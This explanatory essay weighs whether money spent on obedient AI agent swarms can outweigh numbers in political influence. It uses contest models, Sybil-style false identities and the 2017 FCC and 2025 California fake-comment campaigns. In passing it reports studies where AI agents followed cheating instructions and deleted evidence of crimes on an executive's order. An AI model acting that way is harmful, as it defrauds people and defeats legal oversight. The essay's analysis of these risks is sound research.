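# Money, AI agents and political influence: whether spending can outweigh the number of people who hold a view

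## How influence could depend on spending rather than numbers

An AI agent is a computer program, usually running on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It can look things up, write, post, send messages and answer replies with little supervision, and one person can run many agents at once. Political influence, the power to shape what the public believes and what governments do, might therefore come to depend more on what a person spends on agents than on how many people share that person's view.

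Suppose two people care equally about a proposed ban on night flights at a city airport. A nurse who lives under the flight path supports the ban and has one AI assistant, which helps her write to the council and the local newspaper. The owner of a cargo airline opposes the ban and can pay for a million agents. The nurse and the owner are both *principals*, the people or organisations whose instructions agents carry out. Their agents are *obedient*, meaning that they pursue the principal's goals over many steps without judging those goals. The owner's agents form a *swarm*, a group that one principal runs and coordinates. If everyone in the city, including the owner, had one assistant of similar ability, the city would be at *parity*, where AI adds no advantage for the rich. Proposals to give each person an equal assistant aim for parity.

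### Four meanings of influence

Whether the owner has a million times the nurse's influence depends on what "influence" means. It can mean how many messages a principal sends, how many people those messages reach, how many opinions change, or how many decisions change.

Twice as many agents can write about twice as many letters, but whether those letters have any influence depends on people and institutions outside the owner's control. Spam filters and ranking systems drop many messages and readers have limited time, so ten times as many messages may reach far fewer than ten times as many people. Some of those people already agree, and others stop reading after a line. A changed opinion changes a decision only if someone with power responds to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner's agents send a million messages, that 50,000 people read one, and that one reader in a hundred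 changes sides. Those 500 people could decide an election in a council ward with a margin of 300 votes, but they would probably not decide anything if they were spread across a whole country.

A campaign can also influence a decision without first changing what people think. A councillor who mistakes a pile of letters for public opinion may change her vote even though no resident has changed their mind. So a gain in one kind of influence is weak evidence of a gain in the next, and a campaign that changes no opinions may still have succeeded.

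### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) describes three forms that the gap between the nurse and the airline owner can take. *Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on what companies sell, what the law permits, price, language and skill. *Quality* covers how well each agent reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which outside tools and data it can reach, and its disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service). *Quantity* is how many agents a person can run.

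Giving each person an equal assistant would address availability and quality, but unless the proposal also limited how many agents anyone may run, a person with one good assistant could still face a person with a million. A rich buyer cannot purchase a better model than anyone has built, and may well use the same one as a buyer of modest means, but the number of copies has no obvious limit except the budget. Sharp and colleagues compare using many agents to directing a distributed workforce, and they count this "scalable delegation" among the things that set agents apart from earlier technological divides. They argue that well-resourced political actors could use swarms to run coordinated influence campaigns, overwhelm public consultations or generate personalised propaganda. They also describe how cheap agents could draft policy proposals and manage campaigns for grassroots groups. Their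 paper is a conceptual framework and does not measure any of these effects. Its research agenda begins with better ways to track who deploys how many agents.

Sharp and colleagues point out that returns may fall sharply as similar agents are added, because their outputs overlap. Part of their evidence comes from *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of small language models solved problems by voting or debate. Across seven benchmarks, two diverse agents could match or exceed sixteen identical ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, groups that voted without a mix of personas scored 86.5 with two agents and 89.7 with sixteen. Yang and colleagues argue that two agents that reason in the same way supply only one "effective channel" of information. In their model, a group with K such channels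 recovers at least a fraction 1 − e^(−αK) of the information it lacks, where α is the chance that a new channel turns up something the others missed. This lower bound rises quickly with K and then flattens. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes performance that rises, peaks and then declines as copies of one model join a group, because redundant and conflicting reasoning accumulates.

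In the airport case, these findings are a reason to expect falling returns from adding agents to plan the campaign, but a much weaker reason to expect them from adding agents to reach residents. The experiments used questions with right answers, and once a group has found the answer, further agents have nothing to add. The same reasoning fits a swarm whose members all work on one campaign strategy. But agents writing to a million different residents can all have the same idea, as long as each has a different reader. A principal who can afford a million agents can also afford to mix models and personas.

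### The contest formula

Economists have a standard way to write down how resources turn into success when several parties compete. Each party's share is its resources, x, raised to a power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all parties:

share of one party = x^r ÷ (sum of x^r over all parties)

The exponent r represents the returns to spending. At r = 1, influence grows in proportion to resources. Between 0 and 1, each added unit of resources brings less influence than the last. At r = 0, each party counts equally, whatever its resources. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and one below 1 "poor-rewarding".

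The formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 article *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted 2001), about the effort people spend on winning a privilege such as a monopoly licence. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, later derived it from axioms. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that how two parties fare against each other depends only on their own efforts. If more effort also always improves a party's chances, then its chance of winning must be a function of its effort divided by the sum of that function over all parties. If, in addition, nothing changes when everyone's resources grow by the same factor, the function must be a power, x^r.

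Because of that last condition, if agents become ten times cheaper for both the nurse and the airline owner, their shares stay the same. In this model, AI can shift influence only if access to it is unequal, if r changes, or if the apparent number of parties no longer matches the real number.

Suppose a million residents want the ban, with one assistant each, and the owner runs a million agents against them. Each agent counts as one unit of resources, and a person's weight is their resources raised to the power r. At r = 1, the owner weighs as much as all the residents together and so holds 50% of the influence. At r = 0.5, each resident still has a weight of 1, but the owner's weight is the square root of a million, or 1,000. The owner's share is then 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 0.1%, and reaching 50% would take a trillion agents. At r = 0.9, the owner's share with a million agents is about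 20%.

The four meanings of influence probably have different values of r. If each depends on the one before through its own exponent, the exponents multiply. Volume might grow in proportion to the number of agents, while reach grows with volume to the power 0.8, opinions with reach to the power 0.8, and decisions with opinions to the power 0.8. The exponent from agents to decisions is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With these mild losses at each step, the owner would have roughly a tenth of one per cent of the influence over decisions, even though the swarm sent half of all messages.

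All of this assumes that public opinion behaves like a Tullock contest, which is open to dispute but has precedent. In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) list advertising, lobbying and political campaigns among the fields where economists use such functions. They also review a model in which a judge applies Bayes' rule to evidence from two sides without seeing how much effort either made, and they think the model extends to voters. A resident who reads twenty letters and cannot tell that one principal paid for them all is in a similar position.

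In Tullock's formula, a side that invests nothing gets nothing if its opponent invests anything. Hirshleifer (1989) raised this problem in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. It seems more serious for opinion than for the conflicts he had in mind, because residents without an assistant still hold views and vote. He proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the parties' resources and a side can keep some share without spending. At this scale, the alternative behaves very differently from Tullock's formula, giving the owner about 2% of the influence when its steepness parameter is 0.00001 and 99.8% when it is 0.00002. The independence axiom is doubtful too, because a third campaign that repeats the nurse's arguments badly could hurt her side and help the owner's. Hirshleifer also notes that the result can be either a chance of winning everything or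 a share of the prize. A share suits opinions, while a chance suits a decision such as the ban, which the council either adopts or rejects.

The theory also doesn't give a value for r. Jia and colleagues discuss how hard it is to estimate contest functions from real data, where cause can run both ways. Popular candidates attract money, so spending and success go together even if spending achieves little. The formula is best used to see what would follow from a given r.

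### What false identities do to the result

The low figure at r = 0.5 depends on the residents, the newspaper and the council knowing that the million agents belong to one principal. Suppose the owner divides the resources x equally among n invented people. Each of them weighs (x/n)^r, and together they weigh

n × (x/n)^r = n^(1−r) × x^r

Splitting therefore multiplies the owner's weight by n^(1−r). If a million agents pose as a million residents and r = 0.5, the multiplier is 1,000, which raises the owner's weight from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and brings the owner back to 50%. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a Sybil attack.

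| Returns to spending (r) | Owner runs the swarm openly | Swarm poses as 10,000 people | Swarm poses as 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 24% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The gain from posing as several people is largest in the top row, where only the number of people counts. The more weight a system gives to numbers over spending, the more influence each false person adds. At r = 1 there is no reason to pretend. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved the corresponding result for Bitcoin, whose protocol rewards people for contributing computing power. A reward proportional to computing power gives nobody a reason to split into several accounts, but a reward proportional to its square root does. If the reward is proportional to the square,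 which corresponds to r = 2, people gain by pooling but not by splitting. The proportional rule was the only one that met their full set of conditions, which include resistance both to splitting and to a form of pooling. This is awkward for politics, because any arrangement that favours numbers over money has to be able to tell who is a separate person.

Some designers of decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote with digital tokens, want voting power to grow with the square root of a member's tokens, so that large holders dominate less. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that under any rule of this general type, the voting power of an attacker who uses false identities still ends up growing in proportion to the budget, even with a fee for every extra account. The fees change only how much power each token buys. Bennett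 and colleagues also replayed fifty past votes in five organisations. They found that taking over an average vote at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, would cost about $303 million if power were proportional to tokens and about $75,000 under the square-root rule with split accounts. The same $75,000 in a single account would yield 0.38% of the votes needed.

Their formula for the square-root case is the budget divided by twice the square root of the cost per identity. In the airport example, if a convincing false resident costs as much as one agent, the owner does best with 500,000 of them and gets 33% of the influence. The share drops to 5% if each false resident costs as much as a hundred agents, and to 0.5% if each costs as much as ten thousand. If an identity costs a hundredth as much as an agent, the owner gets 83%, more than the table allows, because each agent can then pose as many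 people. The price of a believable identity matters as much as the price of the agents. A personhood credential, a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person, would raise the price of a believable false identity.

These organisations count votes exactly, and the study assumes that honest members do not react to the attack. Public opinion is not counted this way, and residents may distrust a crowd of supporters that appears suddenly. The result should apply best where responses are counted, such as in a consultation that reports the number for and against. It should apply less well to conversation, where an argument may succeed or fail regardless of how many people seem to share it.

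## The argument that money buys more influence when agents obey

In the contest formula, AI can shift influence towards the rich if it raises the returns to spending. The main reason to expect this is that agents could replace staff. Someone who spends a fortune on politics has to turn the money into work, such as research, speeches, letters, phone calls and meetings with officials. Until recently only people could do this work, and good people are scarce and sometimes unwilling. Obedient agents could remove both limits. In the strongest version of the argument, the amount of political work a principal can command then depends only on their budget, so one rich sponsor can out-campaign a million people who hold another view.

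### Scarce talent and unwilling staff

The airline owner could hire fifty people in a day to hand out leaflets, but a brilliant campaign director would be much harder to hire. Few exist, an owner who knows little about campaigns may not recognise one, and many of the best work only for causes they believe in. Beyond some point, more money buys only more mediocre staff. AI agents change this because they can be copied, so any customer can buy one that plans campaigns well.

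Copying also helps the nurse. Rich people have long paid for lawyers, speechwriters and pollsters, while poorer people have mostly gone without. If a cheap assistant drafts a competent legal objection to night flights, the nurse gets help she never had, while the owner only saves money on help he already had. So agents may narrow the gap at first. The argument that money wins is stronger later, when the two sides differ only in how many copies they run.

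Staff can also refuse an order, tell a journalist about it or resign. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and machines respond to dishonest instructions. In one game, an agent reports ten die rolls, and higher numbers earn more money. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for the agent in ordinary language, and some asked for full cheating. The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for following them. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, 42% of the people complied with requests for full cheating, compared with 93% of the machine agents. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, 26% of the people and 61% of the machine agents complied.

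The stakes were a few cents and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to a political campaign in 2026. They still help show how refusal hinders a principal. A principal who needs 100 people for a dishonest task has to ask about 240 if 42% agree. A rich principal can afford that. The bigger problem is that the 140 or so people who refused now know about the plan. If each of them has a one in a hundred chance of telling a journalist, the chance of a leak is about three in four. Agents that refuse don't usually contact journalists. Human refusal therefore limits secret wrongdoing more than it limits ordinary lobbying, which most staff have no reason to refuse.

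A principal may not need to ask for anything dishonest. In earlier experiments in the same series, 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When participants instead set a dial for a machine, somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. Telling a swarm to "win the consultation" similarly sets a goal without asking for dishonesty. With written instructions, however, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence in the die-roll game that principals asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people to.

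How far agents obey also depends on how developers train them. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to delete messages that contain evidence of crimes. Some agents reasoned openly about the crime and then deleted the messages. In one response, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, refused and asked colleagues to call the emergency services for an employee who might be hurt. Köbis and colleagues reduced cheating by adding explicit prohibitions, but only task-specific prohibitions worked well, and even those usually left some cheating.

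*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people often expect a human subordinate to question or override an illegal order, and that current AI systems may lack the judgement to do so. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes a concern from earlier work that digital workplaces could also take away human workers' ability to disobey. A clerk who disagrees with an order can quietly delay a paper file, but has less room to do so when software moves the file automatically.

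Developers partly replace the check that staff provided when they could refuse to work on a campaign. If a developer trains its model to refuse a kind of campaign, every copy refuses, which is more thorough than relying on individual employees to object. If the developer doesn't, or if whoever is running the campaign uses a modified model on private machines, hardly anyone is left to object.

### The capital argument and the replies to it

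*Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, makes a broader argument that treats politics as one part of a change in the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as factories, data centres and software, along with the money to buy them. If AI does the work, owners of capital can get results without persuading anyone to work for them. Most other people would lose their main source of leverage, because a strike has little effect when nobody needs the workers. Governments would also lose a practical reason to look after their citizens, since a strong economy would no longer require an educated and fairly free population.

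Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to the essay, describes what would happen if everyone had about equally good AI advice on investments. Everyone's savings would grow at the same rate, so the economy might grow enormously, but each person's share of the wealth would stay the same. Equal assistants would therefore preserve existing inequality.

Others expect the gap to widen. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, partly because large funds can hire better managers and have access to more investments. AI could give small savers a better manager, but not necessarily access to the same investments. Trammell and Patel argue that with full automation the share of income that goes to owners of machines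 would approach 100%, and that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both claims in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026).

Some of the other replies accept that capital will matter more but doubt that its present owners will keep it. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, notes that the argument depends on governments and other powers respecting property claims indefinitely and at any scale. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* compares present owners to nobles who lost their wealth to revolutionaries, and adds that owners could also lose it through laws and financial rules too complex for them to follow. These doubts could imply either less or more spending on political influence, since an owner who expects to lose a fortune to a change in the rules has more reason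 to spend part of it on influencing the people who write them.

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt the original essay. The most relevant to politics is that governments may intervene. Several AI companies, or many smaller institutions with their own AI, might keep each other in check, so that nobody could overthrow an elected government. Voters who now oppose wealth taxes might then support them, and high enough taxes would gradually reduce differences in wealth. Alexander thinks this outcome is "pretty likely".

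His reply depends on voters who can still make up their own minds about a wealth tax. If owners of capital can buy enough persuasion to defeat the tax, voters will have the formal power to pass it but never use it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals for sharing the gains from AGI, and every such proposal needs a government willing to adopt it. The economic debate therefore depends on how far money can sway a majority.

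### Kunievsky's model with one elite

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what an elite in power would do if persuasion became cheap. The model leaves open whether the elite cares about the public good or its own profit. The public faces two policies. Suppose they are a ban on night flights and no ban, and let p be the share of the public that supports the ban. The ban passes if p is above one half and fails if p is below it, and at exactly one half the elite chooses. The elite receives a benefit H if it gets the policy it wants and nothing otherwise.

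The elite pays a cost c(x) to move public opinion by a distance x. Each further step costs more than the last (the cost is convex), because a small group is easier to win over than a whole society.

Suppose the elite faces a single decision. If the majority already agrees with it, it has no reason to spend. If the majority disagrees, the cheapest way to win is to bring support to exactly one half, since anything beyond that costs more and gains nothing. The elite does this only if the cost is no more than H. Its *reach*, the greatest distance over which a campaign is worth the money, is therefore the solution of

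c(reach) = H

When Kunievsky runs the model on a computer, he uses the cost k × x², which makes the reach the square root of H ÷ k. If H = 1 and k = 100, the reach is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. An elite can then win from 40% support, where it just breaks even because the shift costs 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as H. If k falls fourfold to 25, the reach doubles to 20 points and the elite can win from 30%.

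In terms of the contest formula, returns are falling here, since opinion moves with the square root of spending. But under majority rule, a principal needs only enough influence to close the gap to a majority, so the elite still gets the whole decision whenever it can reach one. A low r for opinions is therefore less reassuring when the public is already closely divided.

The model's result is less obvious when the elite may change its mind. Suppose a city government opposes the ban this year but thinks there is an even chance that it will want the ban next year, and values next year's result at nine tenths of this year's. Support for the ban stands at 42% and k is 100. The government already has the majority it wants, but if it changes its mind, it will have to pay 100 × 0.08², or 0.64, to bring support up to half. It does better to spend a little now to raise support to about 44.5%, which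 cuts its expected cost over the two years from 0.29 to 0.20.

Kunievsky calls this tendency the "polarization pull". He proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because a divided public is cheap to tip either way. The result also holds when the game never ends. The pull is stronger when persuasion is cheaper. If support for the ban were 35%, the government in the example would leave it there at k = 100 but raise it to about 40% at k = 25, where persuasion is cheaper.

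The pull depends on the elite's uncertainty about its own future aims. The airline owner will still oppose the ban next year, so he has no reason to strengthen its supporters. If the example assumes no chance that the elite will change its mind, the extra spending disappears. The result fits a government or party with shifting priorities better than a company with a settled interest. Cheap persuasion matters to the company mainly because it extends the company's reach.

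### Two rival elites and the semi-lock

Kunievsky then adds a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy, and lets the two take turns in power. Near an even split, the second elite can cheaply reverse whatever the first does. The first can prevent this by pushing the majority just outside its rival's reach, into what he calls a *semi-lock* region. At k = 100 and H = 1, these regions begin at 60% support on one side and 40% on the other.

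Suppose the elite in power wants the ban, has 55% support, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it will still want the ban when its rival governs. If it does nothing, it gets a benefit of 1 now and nothing later, since the rival will tip the majority back. If it pays 100 × 0.05², or 0.25, to raise support to 60%, the rival will find a reversal too expensive. Later benefits again have a weight of 0.9, so the expected later benefit is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The total is 1 + 0.81 − 0.25, or 1.56, which is more than 1, so the elite pays. The lock is only partial because the majority stays in place even if the first elite changes its mind, and then works against it.

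| Cost of moving opinion (k), with H = 1 | Reach | Lowest support from which an elite can win | Support that an equal rival can't profitably overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 points | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 10 points | 40% | 60% |
| 25 | 20 points | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 50 points | 0% | 100% |

As persuasion gets cheaper, a majority has to be larger to be safe, and when the cost parameter k is below 4, even unanimous support is not safe. In the model's 600-period simulations, opinion can settle into a stable majority when persuasion is expensive, because each elite deters the other from disturbing it. When persuasion is cheap, this deterrence fails and opinion drifts to an even split.

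### What the model leaves out

AI lowers the cost of producing messages, but this may have little effect on k, the cost of changing opinions. Suppose that staff and production make up a fifth of k, and that the rest comes from people's resistance to persuasion and the difficulty of getting their attention. Agents that worked for free would then lower k from 100 to 80, and the reach would grow from 10 points to about 11. For k to fall to 25, staff and production would have to make up three quarters of it. Experiments that measure how far AI conversations move opinions are one way to find out which case is closer to the truth.

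In the model, opinion stays where the last campaign left it, and citizens neither argue with one another nor have agents of their own. If the nurse and her neighbours used their assistants to check the owner's claims and answer them, the owner would have to spend more to shift opinion by each point. Attention is also limited, so each new campaign makes it harder for the others to be heard. The model's convex cost means that each further point costs a campaign more than the last, but it leaves out the effect of one campaign on another.

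The model also has no rich and poor, which is a serious gap for the question of money. Both elites have the same H and the same cost function, and only the one in power can campaign. Under the formula for reach, if one elite faced k = 25 and the other k = 100, the first could overturn a majority of up to 70%, and the second only one of up to 60%. The stronger elite could then hold its position with 60% support, while the weaker one would need 70%.

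The same formula applies to the airport if H is what a result is worth in money. Suppose it costs £1 million to move opinion in the city by 10 points, and the ban would cost the airline owner £1 million. His reach is 10 points. A resident who would pay £1,000 for quiet nights has a reach of about a third of a point. A thousand such residents could match the owner if they pooled their money, but each would do better by letting the others pay. So money has an advantage even where many people care, because the owner doesn't have to organise anyone. Cheap agents might reduce this advantage, since they could also find the thousand residents and collect their money.

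Rival spenders cancel out only under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose a hotel owner next to the airport wants quiet nights and spends as much as the airline owner. If their campaigns are equally good and reach the same people at the same time, the contest formula gives them equal weight at any value of r, and the residents' own views decide the outcome. The two elites in Kunievsky's model are equally strong but don't cancel out, because they take turns. Whoever campaigns last wins if the majority is within reach.

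Rich rivals also often want the same thing. Both owners might oppose a higher tax on commercial property, and then there may be no large spender on the other side. Even when two campaigns cancel each other out, they can reduce the influence of people who hold a third position. Suppose a million residents, with one assistant each, want to keep the night flights but move the flight path away from a poor district. If each owner runs a million agents for his own position, the residents have a third of the influence at r = 1, compared with half if they faced only one owner.

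### A moral view that is still in the minority

Suppose a fifth of the public thinks that a common farming practice is cruel and should be illegal. In the model, opinion moves only when an elite pays to move it, so the view can't gain support without a sponsor. At k = 100, a sponsor would have to pay 100 × 0.3², or 9, to raise support from 20% to 50% in one campaign, so the ban would have to be worth nine times the usual benefit. At k = 11, the campaign would be just about worthwhile. Cheaper persuasion could therefore help a moral minority if someone with money agrees with it.

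A semi-lock works against such a view. The elite in power can keep opposition to the ban large enough that a rival won't bother to campaign, without having to show that the farming practice is acceptable. Opinion polls would show a settled majority, and politicians would see little reason to raise the subject. Kunievsky describes a locked public as cohesive and less polarised, but a view that might be right could stay at 20% support because nobody finds it profitable to argue for it. The same lock would protect the view if it ever won, whether or not it was right.

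A movement can escape the lock by shifting opinion gradually, because in the model the cost in each period rises with the square of the distance opinion moves. At k = 100, a shift of 30 points costs 9 in one go, 3 in three equal steps, and only 0.3 in thirty steps of one point each. A patient movement can therefore afford a shift that would ruin one that tried to make it all at once. Its opponents, when they are in power, can undo each step at the same low cost, so the outcome may depend on who keeps going longer. Moral minorities have often had an advantage because their members will work unpaid for decades, while an opponent who relies on hired staff has to pay for every year. Obedient agents would let that opponent keep going for as long as the money lasts.

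## Public comments bought in bulk: the US telecoms regulator in 2017 and a California air board in 2025

When a US regulator wants to change a rule, it usually has to publish the proposal and accept comments from anyone. The comments are written and carry names, so officials, journalists and campaigners can count them. A person or group with money therefore has a lot to gain from making its view look widely held. In 2017 the US broadband industry paid for millions of comments submitted under the names of people who knew nothing about them. In 2025 a consultant in Southern California hired a company that delivered more than 20,000 comments, and it is still unclear how many of the people named had agreed to them.

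### Net neutrality in 2017

Under President Obama, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted net neutrality rules to make internet providers treat all websites and apps alike. The rules barred providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. When the FCC proposed to repeal them in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. Letitia James, the Attorney General of New York, reported in May 2021 that 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

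At least 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign by Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups whose members include AT&T and Comcast. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to attract people with gift cards and sweepstakes and then ask them to support the repeal. Almost all of the lead generators made up the responses instead, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. They sent the comments to the FCC in the names of real people, and they also sent Congress more than 500,000 fake letters.

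Some lead generators copied names from lists they already held, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). James's investigators found that other names came from a data breach or an earlier FCC consultation, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Two US senators complained to the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, that someone had used their names to express views they didn't hold.

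Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, put the industry's spending on the fake comments at $4.2 million. That is about 49 cents per comment, or 47 cents if the money also paid for the letters to Congress. At that price, the airline owner could send the city council a million letters against the ban on night flights for about half a million dollars.

The text of the comments must have cost very little. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings commentary by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports that only 6% of the comments in the whole consultation were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of all submissions. So the industry was mainly paying for people who would lend their names, but the lead generators didn't recruit any. Free text from a language model would have cut the bill only slightly.

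The other large batch of fake comments cost far less to produce. More than 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality, and about 7.7 million of those apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Using an automated script, he produced nearly as many fake comments as an industry that spent $4.2 million. The volume on each side therefore depended mostly on who was willing to cheat, and was a poor guide to that side's money or its number of real supporters.

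Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The broadband companies paid no penalty. James found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law, but she criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Someone who pays a contractor for large numbers of comments can get dishonest results without asking for them, like the people in the die-roll experiments who set a machine's dial towards profit.

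The FCC repealed the rules. The number of comments probably doesn't explain this, since the losing side had more fake ones. The industry's aim, in a phrase Arbel quotes, was to provide "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. A commissioner who already wants to repeal a rule can point to millions of supportive comments when critics call the decision unpopular. That may be worth $4.2 million to an industry even if no commissioner changes their vote, and there is no good evidence that any did. The repetitive comments were easy to detect, and Kreps and Kriner write that the government foiled the manipulation for this reason. But the repeal still went ahead, and James published her findings more than three years later.

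### The South Coast air board in 2025

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules about gas furnaces and gas water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. People could still have bought gas appliances. But according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have had to raise the share of electric heat pumps in their sales to 30% by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and to pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

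Before the Southern California air board voted on pollution rules in June 2025, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

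Klink, a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, has not said who paid. The firm's clients include Sempra, whose subsidiary, the Southern California Gas Company, publicly opposed the rules. That is a reason to ask whether Sempra paid, but the firm has more than 100 clients, and nobody has published evidence linking Sempra's money to the emails.

Klink described the campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He said CiviClick knew which local people would respond, guaranteed its results and met its targets early in two rounds. Between the rounds, the district changed its proposal, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. The second round brought about three times as many letters as the first, according to the copy of the interview on CiviClick's website. CiviClick's chief executive,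 Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database.

On Clevinger's account, about one in 25 of the people contacted sent a message. Even if all of them knew what they were sending, the board could learn little about public opinion from the total. If supporters of the rules had also contacted half a million people and persuaded one in 25, the board would have received another 20,000 emails, this time in favour. Southern Californians' opinions would be the same in both cases, and the only difference would be how many people each side could afford to ask. The 20,000 senders are about 0.1% of the district's population, and anyone who paid for the search could find that many supporters for almost any position on an appliance rule.

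The district also doubted that the senders were genuine. Its staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. If those five were a random sample, the share of named people who knew nothing about the emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, or 3,000 to 19,000 people. They probably weren't, because people who are surprised to see their name on a letter may be more likely to answer, and messages to false email addresses reach nobody. The district said it could not draw a firm conclusion about the whole batch from this result.

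One email also thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. This suggests that whoever wrote the text paid little attention to the recipient, which could happen with or without AI. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weak evidence of fraud, since a platform may send all its users' messages from one account.

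After the Los Angeles Times published its article, Clevinger told the paper that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, though he said CiviClick uses it in others. He suggested that the three people who disowned their emails might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. When reporters asked how the company had found the senders and produced the messages, he cited confidentiality agreements. Klink said the campaign had educated residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of Clevinger's denial about AI.

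For the board, whether the people named had agreed matters more than whether AI wrote the letters. A resident who asks a language model to tidy up a letter is still expressing a view, while a letter sent in someone's name without their agreement is forged even if a person typed every word. Even if the California case turns out to involve no AI text, it would be a useful guide to what agents could do, because an agent can carry out the same steps (choosing targets, writing to them, collecting replies and sending letters) at much lower cost.

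It is uncertain whether the emails changed the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in his interview that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide". But Klink and CiviClick were advertising their services, and the rule's supporters have a motive to blame fake opposition for their defeat. The agency's spokeswoman would not say whether the campaign influenced the board.

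The board was also under heavy pressure from other sources. US Attorney Bill Essayli warned it in the weeks before the vote that his office would challenge bans or penalties on gas appliances in court, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times article as it stood before Clevinger's denial. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances. Janet Nguyen, a board member, gave the same reason for voting no. These pressures might have produced a no vote without the emails. But the vote was 7 to 5, so the emails could have decided the result by swaying only two members.

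### The Bay Area emails

A smaller campaign targeted the Bay Area Air District, which covers nine counties around San Francisco. In 2023 the district adopted a rule that in practice requires owners to replace a broken gas water heater with an electric one. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business group called the Bay Area Council, later used a platform called Speak4 to send board members emails in the names of local residents, requesting more study of the economic effects of the district's rules. Speak4 also advertises its use of AI.

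The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent without the consent of the people named, according to the Sierra Club (2026). One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said his letter was forged.

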